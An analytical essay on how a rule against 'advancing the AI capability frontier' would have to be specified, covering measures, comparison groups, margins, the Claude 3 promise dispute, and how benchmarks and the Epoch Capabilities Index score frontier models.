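# Defining what it means to advance the AI capability frontier

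## What a rule against advancing the frontier has to specify

The AI capability frontier is the highest capability that any AI model in a stated comparison group has reached at a stated time. A few companies train models at or near the frontier, and some of them describe themselves as safety-focused, meaning that they build powerful models partly to learn how to make such models safe. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI accept this work only if the company does not advance the frontier. This condition comes up most often in arguments about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose early statements several people took as a promise not to advance the frontier. The condition is incomplete, because nobody can check whether a company has met it without first settling how to measure capability, which models to compare, how large a lead counts, which act of the company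 counts, and who decides.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-focused company should be near the frontier because some safety research needs large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods do not work on small models, and if large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic also acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind everybody else's.

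The opposing worry is about racing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, described the usual case against frontier companies when he was about to join one. The charge is that they intensify the race among developers, bring forward the arrival of very powerful systems, and may eventually deploy systems that destroy humanity. He still judged Anthropic a net good in expectation, with less confidence than he would have liked, because he thought the good a frontier company is unusually well placed to do outweighs its marginal contribution to the race. He also wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway.

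A condition against advancing the frontier fits that kind of justification rather well. If somebody else has already built a model at least as good, a company's new model arguably adds little to the danger. A company in the lead cannot make this defence of its best model and can only predict that a rival would soon have matched it. The argument has a gap, since a follower close behind may frighten the leader into hurrying and so speed up the race without ever holding the lead. But it explains why people who accept near-frontier research might still object to a company's going first.

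### The general form

Take a new model m. In general form, the test is that m advances the frontier if

**c(m) > max { c(r) : r in R(t) } + δ**

The symbols have the following meanings.

- c is the measure, a function that gives each model a number, with higher numbers for more capable models.
- R(t) is the comparison group, the set of models that count on date t. The letter r stands for any one of them, and m itself is not a member.
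- max { c(r) : r in R(t) } is the highest score in that group, which is to say the frontier on date t.
- δ is the margin, zero or some positive number of points on the same scale as c.
- t is the date of the event that the rule covers: the end of training, the start of internal deployment (the company's use of the model for its own work), release to customers, or publication of a method.

The person or body that decides has no symbol, but somebody has to supply every value in the inequality.

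Whether a release breaks the rule can depend heavily on R. Suppose the best released model scores 150 on some index, and a company's rival has an unreleased model that scores 156. The company then releases a model that scores 153, under a rule with a margin of zero. The public frontier, which covers only models that customers or the public can use, is at 150, so the new model advances it by three points. The private frontier, which covers all trained models, including those that companies keep to themselves, is at 156, so the new model falls three points short of it. The release therefore breaks a rule about the public frontier but complies with one about the private frontier.

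Every released model is also a trained model, so the private frontier can never lie below the public frontier. A model that advances the private frontier therefore also advances the public one, given the same measure, margin and date, but the example shows that the reverse does not hold. More generally, adding models to R can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a company that wants a lenient rule has a reason to argue for a wide comparison group and to suggest that its rivals have better models they haven't released.

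### What each choice changes

The most familiar measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. A model may lead in programming and trail in biology, so a company that can pick its benchmark after seeing the results can probably find one on which its model does not lead.

A model's capability also changes over time. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they train it further on curated examples and graded attempts to sharpen its skills and shape its behaviour. Its score can change even after post-training. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, listed better prompts, tools such as web browsers, and supporting software among the ways to improve a model without much further computation. It added that researchers and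 users frequently discover abilities that testing before deployment had missed. So c(m) is not fixed. A model might score 148 at release and 152 six months later with better tools, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the later gain counts.

The rule also has to specify whether the comparison group, R, includes the company's own earlier models. Suppose that the company's best released model scores 155, its rivals' best scores 150, and the margin is five points. A new model that scores 158 breaches the rule if R contains only rivals' models, because it exceeds the best of them by eight points. It does not breach the rule if R also contains the company's own models, because it exceeds the best of those by only three. A company gains more from including its own models in R the further it already leads its rivals.

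Some margin is hard to avoid, because benchmark scores contain error and a one-point lead may be noise. But a margin limits only the size of each advance, not the total, unless the rule also limits how often a company may use it. Suppose the margin is again five points and R includes the company's own models. Starting from a frontier of 150, the company can release models at 154, 158, 162, 166 and 170, raising the frontier by twenty points without breaching the rule. If R excludes its own models, the company can't do this alone, but two companies under the same rule can still raise the frontier by passing each other four points at a time.

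Whether a rule applies to training or to release determines whether a company may keep a stronger model than it sells. Suppose the best released model scores 150, and a company trains a model that scores 160 but doesn't release it. The company then makes a cheaper model for customers by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the cheaper model scores 149. The company complies with a rule about release, but it broke a rule about training when it finished the stronger model, at least if no rival had a private model as good.

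A rule about training poses a particular problem because the company must decide to train a model before anyone knows how it will score. The UK government's discussion paper described average performance as fairly predictable from the amount of computation and data, but found no reliable way to predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. A company could therefore break the rule by accident, or claim afterwards that the breach was accidental.

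In a post that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a rule about internal deployment, under which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everybody else would have access to it. He called this an easy way to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work, though he did not think people should try to slow it. He wrote that the frontier would "by definition" not advance under this arrangement. That does not follow if the frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached, because other laboratories could use the top model to train a better one, and the leader could still train a better one with its own staff and older models. Howard's conclusion holds only if "advance" is defined more narrowly, as the leader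 using its best model to extend its own lead.

Publication fits the formula least well because a paper has no score. To apply the formula, one would have to estimate the best model another company could train with the paper's help and use that model as m.

Who should judge compliance is hardest to settle when the standard is the private frontier, because a company knows its own unreleased models but can often only guess at its rivals'. In the example with scores of 150, 153 and 156, the company has complied with a rule about the private frontier but may be unable to know this. An outsider with access to several companies could know it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors of roughly this sort, who would have secure access to non-public information and examine internal deployment as well as released products. The proposed audits are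 meant to verify companies' claims about safety and security, but an auditor of a frontier rule would need much the same access. The paper describes four levels of assurance and judges that the upper two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company itself, which is weak evidence that the company has no stronger model on its servers.

### Official definitions of a frontier model

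Governments and companies have had to define "frontier model" for their own purposes, such as deciding whom to invite to a summit or admit to an industry body. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that they have not agreed on one definition. Several of the best-known definitions are relative, so whether a model counts as frontier depends on the other models of its time.

The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley Park meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit used very similar words. "General-purpose" here means able to perform a wide variety of tasks, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a system that only predicts protein shapes falls outside the definition,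 however good it is.

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, their joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*) defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The Forum's *Our mission* now gives a looser definition, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made this definition wider than the current state of the art to include more organisations. Brundage and colleagues set a similar threshold, at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art.

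These differences affect any rule that lets a company build frontier models so long as it does not advance the frontier. In the earlier example with a public frontier of 150, suppose the margin is zero and the best model in wide use for at least a year scores 138. Under the Forum's 2023 wording, a frontier model must score above 150, which would advance the frontier, so no company could satisfy the condition. Under the UK wording, a frontier model must score at least 150, so the company's model would have to score exactly 150. Under the Forum's present wording, any score above 138 and up to 150 satisfies the condition. The condition therefore needs either a positive margin or a definition of "frontier model" that includes models somewhat behind the best.

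A definition by a fixed number has no comparison group. The right-hand side of the inequality becomes a constant, K, so a model's status no longer depends on what anyone else has built. Regulators have mostly based the number on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order. It warns that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk.

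*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) starts from the relative definition and suggests that a compute threshold could make it operational. A fixed threshold is easier to apply, but over time it picks out different models than the relative definition does. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year.

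A rule against advancing the frontier that sets a fixed capability limit, K, can permit advances and prohibit models that don't advance the frontier. While the frontier is below K, a company can take the lead and extend it without breaking the rule. Once the frontier has passed K, a company that trails all its rivals breaks the rule with any new model above K. Such a rule limits how capable a model may be, whoever builds it. Some people prefer that limit because they think a model's danger depends on what it can do and hardly at all on whether another company did it first.

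## What Anthropic was understood to have promised before Claude 3

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, some people who follow AI safety accused it of breaking a promise not to push the capability frontier forward. Its launch post described Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three models, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". One of the harshest critics in the comments on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged knowing of no public statement in which Anthropic had made such a promise. The case that Anthropic made it depends on a few published passages, interviews with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and people's memories of private conversations with him.

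### Statements on record

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Critics seized on this published sentence, which in context explains a publication policy. It also concerns the rate of progress across the whole field, which a company could raise without ever having the best model. A few lines later, Anthropic said it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and begun deploying it once the gap to the public state of the art was smaller. Anthropic was reporting one decision and did not state a general rule, though it does look as if the company was waiting for others to go first.

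*Core views* does announce a different kind of commitment, a plan to develop models beyond "a certain capability threshold" only if Anthropic could meet safety standards. The threshold is a fixed limit, K, which adequate safeguards can lift. Anthropic turned the plan into its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its formal commitments therefore included a rule about matching safeguards to a model's dangers, but no rule about who may have the best model.

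Amodei came closer to the supposed promise in interviews. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the acceleration around the turn of that year. He said that after others caused it, Anthropic did a lot of things "to stay on the frontier". He said on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models "way bigger" than other organisations' models, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

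The critic in the LessWrong thread conceded that none of this amounted to saying that Anthropic won't push the frontier, but thought it heavily suggested that Anthropic aimed to stay at least slightly behind. Another participant thought that people had heard "stay behind the frontier" when the actual statements were closer to "stay on the frontier". The second participant has the better case on the wording alone. A company can stay on the frontier by matching or overtaking the leader, and it can build a model slightly bigger than its rivals' without building one that is way bigger.

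### What people remembered

The recollections are more specific. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from a conversation with Amodei with the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's words entered the wider dispute through an online comment that was later deleted. The people who quoted it did not know when the conversation had taken place, and one asked whether it came before or after the Responsible Scaling Policy.

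In the thread about Claude 3, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described the policy as he had understood it after talking with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and create models "at or pushing the frontier" for its safety research. It would give outsiders access only to second-best models, and would wait for somebody else to release more capable models before it did so itself. Gwern thought that the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, even though it could take in longer texts. He also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board over a paper she had co-authored, which mentioned in passing that Anthropic was not pushing the frontier as OpenAI was. If Gwern had the story right,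 some people outside the forums also believed that Anthropic was holding back before Claude 3 appeared.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, remembered things differently. He wrote in the same thread that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining and had never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He described the earlier strategy as "more amorphous": think carefully about when to release, and advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He later added that he had talked regularly with senior staff in those years and had not heard any of them say that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art. Another participant replied that an Anthropic employee had told him the idea was widespread in 2022, and privately sent Hubinger the employee's words. Hubinger thought the participant had misdescribed them, and that the employee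 meant general thoughts about strategy, which nobody had presented as commitments.

These accounts can all be true. A chief executive can tell an investor something he does not tell a prospective employee, so Hubinger's memory is rather weak evidence against a private assurance to Moskovitz. It is better evidence against a settled company policy, which a well-connected researcher would probably have heard about. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* takes a similar middle position, saying that not advancing the frontier was "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but never a hard public commitment. In support, the post cites a remark by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, that the company wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or feeding race dynamics.

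Timing might explain some of the conflict. One commenter inferred from public information that until about mid-2022 Anthropic did intend to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, and that it changed course in the following months, perhaps because ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. ChatGPT came out a month after Gwern's conversation, so he may have heard an accurate account of a policy that was about to end.

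### Whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier

Whatever Amodei had said, Claude 3 could breach it only by advancing the frontier. Anthropic's launch post included a table showing Opus ahead of GPT-4 on most of the common benchmarks. Opus led narrowly on MMLU, a broad test of undergraduate-level knowledge, scoring 86.8 per cent against 86.4, according to *Claude 3* in the newsletter Understanding AI. It had a large lead on GPQA, a set of very hard graduate-level questions. *Claude Doesn't Want to Die*, an essay published on the day of the launch, gives the scores as 50.4 per cent and 35.7. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called the result a really big deal. He wrote that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in this way in the more than twelve months since its release, though he noted that Anthropic had reported the scores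 itself.

Nearly all the GPT-4 scores in the table came from the March 2023 version, which OpenAI had since updated several times under the same name. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* identifies the one exception as the GPQA score, which came from a June 2023 version that did significantly better on benchmarks than the original. At the time, Understanding AI wrongly said the comparison was with GPT-4 Turbo, the newer line OpenAI was selling by then, and *Claude Doesn't Want to Die* wrongly attributed the GPQA score to GPT-4's release version.

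Opus fared less well against GPT-4 Turbo. In a footnote to its table, Anthropic said that the comparison covered commercially available models with published evaluations, and that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model after optimising their prompts. The LessWrong post's author followed the reference and found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo outscored Opus on every benchmark with scores for both. These included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Opus scored 95.0 per cent, the harder MATH (60.1) and HumanEval, a programming test (84.9). The optimised prompts may have inflated GPT-4 Turbo's scores, and the author set the MMLU comparison aside for that reason. The newer versions had no score on GPQA, but the author thought it plausible that Opus led them all on it by a wide margin.

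Other people ran their own comparisons, which had the advantage that Anthropic did not choose the tests. A commenter tried the models on 267 puzzles from Connections, a *New York Times* word-grouping game, with three prompts for each puzzle and one attempt at each. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the next model, Mistral Large, 17.7. Early voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from competing models, preferred Opus to the first GPT-4 versions but not to GPT-4 Turbo. Both comparisons put Opus close behind the public frontier.

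Using the model moved some people toward the view that it had advanced the frontier. One participant had written that Claude 3 "does not substantially advance" the frontier, then used it for a day in place of GPT-4. He stood by the sentence but now thought that Opus advanced the frontier at least a little, especially in coding and mathematical reasoning, which surprised him given its benchmark scores. Over the following weeks, one of Anthropic's critics became somewhat more convinced that the advance had been meaningful.

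Defenders also pointed out that Claude 3 arrived almost exactly a year after GPT-4, and argued that OpenAI had presumably trained something better since. One commenter on *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* (Miller, 2024) dismissed the launch claims as advertising by a company that needs to be a meaningful player in the industry if others are to adopt its safety agenda. In the commenter's view, Anthropic was claiming to be a little better on some cherry-picked metrics, a year after GPT-4. This argument depends on comparing Claude 3 with the private frontier instead of the public one. It may well be right about OpenAI's unreleased models, but a promise about launches would more naturally refer to models that people could use.

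### What "meaningfully" left open

The people in the dispute agreed on most of the scores but disagreed about whether Anthropic had kept its word, largely because they were applying different rules. The versions of the rule below fill in the general form very differently.

| Version | Measure | Comparison group | Margin | Act covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on the podcast | Size of the model | Other organisations' models | "Way bigger" | Building |
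| Moskovitz's recollection | Unstated | Unstated | "Meaningfully" | Launch |
| Gwern's recollection | Overall capability | Models that others have released | Zero; Anthropic's should be second-best | Release |
| Claims in the launch post | Selected benchmarks | Commercial models with published scores | Unstated | Release |

None of the versions says who decides. In practice the company decided first, and people on forums argued with it afterwards.

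Whether Opus complied depends most on the word "meaningfully", which nobody quantified. If it means a lead of five percentage points on a benchmark, Opus advanced the frontier on GPQA, where it led the GPT-4 result in the table by 14.7 points, but not on MMLU, where it led by 0.4. If it means five points on average across many tests, with GPT-4 Turbo in the comparison group, Opus very probably complied. A later commenter suggested that Anthropic might think in generations, so that only a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would count, in which case almost any single release would comply.

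The word could also refer to consequences. One participant thought Opus was only slightly better than the best published GPT-4, but still worried that it might take enough of OpenAI's customers to make the company hurry its next release. Someone with that worry could call a half-point lead meaningful and dismiss a ten-point lead in some obscure field. An investor mainly concerned about racing might have heard the word this way while the speaker had benchmark scores in mind.

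Gwern's version is much stricter, because it doesn't allow Anthropic's model to lead at all. Under this version, whether Opus broke the promise depends on which model it is compared with. Opus trailed GPT-4 Turbo on the tests both had taken, but it did not trail the GPT-4 of March 2023. The GPT-4 Turbo results were therefore Anthropic's best defence against Gwern's version, but its launch table left them out.

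Critics answered that if Claude 3 did not outperform its peers, the launch post was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled people about its intentions. One of them argued that a commitment like this is enforceable only if people hold a company to its public claims, so announcing a lead should count as a breach whatever later tests show. Another commenter preferred to disregard marketing, arguing that every company exaggerates and that a company's leaders and technical staff often disagree with its advertisements. Judging a company by its own claims requires no testing. But this standard punishes boasting more than advancing the frontier, and a company could comply by releasing a much better model with a modest announcement.

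### A broken assurance or a passing remark

People who think Anthropic broke its word rely mainly on the similarity of accounts from different people. Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, both came away from talking to Amodei with the same understanding. Others said they had heard it from Anthropic employees they preferred not to name. The belief also helped Anthropic by making safety-minded engineers and donors more comfortable with the company, and the critics found it hard to believe that nobody there had noticed. Some of them considered this damaging even if no one had lied, because the company would still have benefited from a misunderstanding it knew about and didn't correct.

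They also pointed to a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That ambition is hard to reconcile with a promise never to be meaningfully ahead. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can withhold its best model and still be too far ahead for new competitors to catch. Another participant suggested that Anthropic might have meant to get ahead of smaller firms such as Mistral while staying level with OpenAI. A critic replied that "anyone", in a document asking for a billion dollars, would surely include OpenAI. The critic's reading is more natural, although fundraising language is poor evidence of a company's plans.

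The other reading is that Anthropic's supporters mistook a passing remark for a promise. Its main advocate in the forum discussions noted that the sentence in *Core views* is one line in a long post, and that people often say they want to avoid something and then do it. He thought people in this community tend to hear statements of present intention as firm commitments and then get very upset when plans change. Another sceptic found it implausible that any company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would refrain for long from advancing the state of the art. He thought anyone who had believed it would should ask what else they had accepted because they wanted it to be true.

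These arguments are strong against the published sentence but much weaker against Moskovitz's recollection. The words attributed to him include a margin ("meaningfully") and an act ("with a launch"), which makes them more specific than a passing remark usually is. But Moskovitz may have added those details himself when summarising a looser conversation, and there is no public record of the conversation to check. Amodei probably told some people in or around 2022 that Anthropic did not intend to lead the race with its releases, and at least one important listener took this as binding, though it is unknown whether Amodei meant it that way.

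### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later criticism

The argument resumed in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* allows that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound by what Moskovitz had heard, but calls it "quite disappointing" that the company had still not clarified its position. In the discussion of that release, a commenter said they had asked Anthropic directly. According to the commenter, the company answered that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release.

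This is one person's report of an answer, but if it is accurate, it weakens the defence that Claude 3 had only caught up. The people who used the GPT-4 Turbo scores to defend Anthropic would have been arguing for a claim that the company itself rejected. The answer doesn't cover what the policy was in 2022. Another commenter thought that Anthropic might have an internal definition of "meaningfully" that its releases satisfied, but that it deserved no credit for a definition it didn't explain. A third, in the thread under *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, recommended treating any laboratory's commitment as a statement of what it currently expects to want, "unless it's hard or costly".

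At the end of 2025, a long online essay accused Anthropic of untrustworthiness and listed the frontier promise first among its charges. The essay describes the promise as releasing a model only after a competitor has released one at the same capability level, which is closer to Gwern's version than to Moskovitz's. It also says, without giving a source, that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, came away with the same impression as Moskovitz. It quotes an account of a conversation in which Anthropic employees described holding back as "our de facto strategic priorities at the time" and said it had never been an explicit commitment. The essay demanded that Anthropic either announce that the policy had changed or explain how its recent models complied.

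The most detailed reply came from a reader who wrote that the essay mixed evidence with inference and made no serious attempt to distinguish deception from an honest change of mind. He would have preferred fewer accusations, each tied to a clear standard that Anthropic had violated. When the essay's author asked for examples, the reader listed six statements about matters such as lobbying and commercial focus, none of which concerned the frontier promise. Another reader thought intent was irrelevant and that what mattered was whether Anthropic would keep future commitments when it had an incentive to break them. But the first reader's objection about standards does apply to the frontier promise. A model slightly better than every rival's would break the promise as the essay states it, but might not break Moskovitz's version, which allows a margin.

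## Leads on benchmarks and composite indices

Small differences between models are usually measured with benchmarks, but chance affects the scores even on a well-run test. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving a typical question, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

### How the set-up changes a score

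A language model taking a test with many steps needs software, called a harness, that shows it each new situation, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier record it can still access. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gave two scores for the model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

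Astra took the lead with either harness, since Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent in July. But the choice of harness could determine whether the next model counts as an advance. Suppose a rival scores 80 per cent with the Standard harness. It advances the frontier by 17.3 points if the frontier is Astra's Standard score, but falls 19.9 points short if the frontier is the highest score anyone has obtained. A company that wanted to appear restrained could compare its own model's Standard score with Astra's 99.9 per cent.

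ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons, and a rule about who leads should probably do the same. But a common harness can understate what a model can do with better software, which matters more for assessing danger than for ranking models.

### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, lost most of its value for ranking models in about fourteen months. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. No later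 model can beat Astra's score by more than 2.4 points, so a rule with a five-point margin on this benchmark would now permit any model.

Benchmarks normally saturate, usually within one to three years according to Epoch AI. Test designers can delay this only by accepting a tradeoff. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range of capability. Spreading the same number of questions over a wide range makes the test last longer, but it leaves few questions for each level of capability, so the results are noisier.

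Some tests also contain mistakes. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports on an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. In the audit, released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had test cases that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote a correct fix for every problem might therefore score no more than about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a lead near the top of the table may partly reflect memorisation.

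### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A composite index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would be misleading because different models have been tested on different benchmarks, and a model with results only on easy ones would score too high.

Epoch's solution comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. The central equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

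**expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

- C is the capability of model m, which is its ECI score.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as C.
- α is the slope of benchmark b, which determines how quickly expected scores rise as capability passes difficulty.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. The expected score is 80 per cent when α(C − D) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and 20 per cent when it equals −1.39. Going from 20 to 80 per cent therefore takes about 2.77/α points of capability. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle test in the ARC series. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes (α) are 0.08 and 0.21, so the same rise in score takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A model that improves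 from 145 to 150 gains 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, so the same advance can look modest or dramatic depending on which test a company reports at launch.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts tests of different difficulty on one scale by using models that have been tested on more than one of them. For example, if benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1 and a model scores 80 per cent on A and 20 per cent on B, its capability is 13.9 points above A's difficulty and 13.9 points below B's. B is therefore about 27.7 points harder than A. An old model that scores 50 per cent on A and a new one that scores 50 per cent on B are then also 27.7 points apart, although they have no test in common. Epoch estimates the capabilities of all models and the difficulties and slopes of all benchmarks together, using only the scores and not release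 dates, developers or compute.

The equation does not fix the scale, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change any expected score. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers have meaning only in comparison with one another. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

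Actual scores vary around the expected ones, and the statistical model lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks. If μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's standard deviation at the midpoint, the standard deviation elsewhere is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). With σ at 5 percentage points, an AI model with an expected score of 90 per cent has a standard deviation of 3 points. Epoch has fitted the statistical model by Bayesian methods since November 2026. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The procedure starts from a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the scores well. This produces a distribution of possible ECI values for each AI model, and Epoch publishes the mean with a 90 per cent interval around it. The two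 anchor models have no interval, and the intervals for all other models describe their positions relative to those two.

Google DeepMind funded the original paper and its researchers helped write it, although Google's models are among those on the scale. Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so anyone can check the calculation for favouritism.

### The margin problem

Epoch AI has published several tables of ECI scores. The first column of scores below comes from its analysis of how long models have held the lead, and the second from its analysis of the frontier's trend, which uses data from 1 September 2026. Both predate the Bayesian update.

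| Model | Release | Score in the analysis of leads | Score on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |

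In the first column, Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.8 points before rounding, GPT-5.3 Codex beats Opus 4.6 by 0.3, and GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.3 Codex by 0.4. With a margin of one point, all three releases comply, yet together they raise the frontier by 1.5 points. GPT-5.4 Pro ends this run of small steps, scoring 1.7 points above the ordinary GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released the same day.

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the 0.8-point lead of Opus 4.6 is about three weeks of progress. The lead is also much smaller than the 90 per cent intervals around the scores in the first column, which are 9 to 12 points wide. Those intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the lead, because an error in the estimated difficulty of a shared benchmark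 moves both models' scores together. Even so, the lead is too small to justify accusing Anthropic of breaking a promise. Codex also came out on the same day, so Opus 4.6 held the record for a few hours at most.

A wider margin would deal with the noise but let more small gains accumulate. In the September data, the reasoning models that followed the first one set twelve successive records between December 2024 and June 2026, raising the frontier by 25.8 points. If R includes every company's released models, ten of those twelve steps fall within a three-point margin. Together, the ten add up to 16.7 points, more than a year's progress at the current rate.

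A rule could prevent this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the frontier at the start of the year. With GPT-5.2 Pro as the baseline and a one-point margin, Opus 4.6 would comply on the scores in the first column, but GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 would both break the rule. This limits the total gain, but the limit falls on whoever releases last. GPT-5.4 would break the rule even though it improved on the best existing model by less than half a point, because earlier releases had used up the allowance.

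The index also bears on the argument about Claude 3. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5, the original GPT-4 126.2 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo 126.0. On these figures Anthropic advanced the public frontier, which would break the strict promise that Gwern remembered, but not one that allowed a margin of half a point. GPT-4 Turbo's position below Claude 3 Opus also weakens the defence of Anthropic that relied on GPT-4 Turbo's benchmark scores. However, the intervals are about seven points wide, so the order of the three models could easily be wrong.

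### Revised scores and rival indices

The two columns also show a further problem, which is that a verdict can change without the company doing anything. By September, Opus 4.6 no longer counted as a record, because its score was now 0.1 points below that of GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex had complied with the one-point margin but was now in breach, at 1.2 points above the previous best. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so new results for some models can change the scores of others that have no new results. It also adds benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven recent additions fed into the index.

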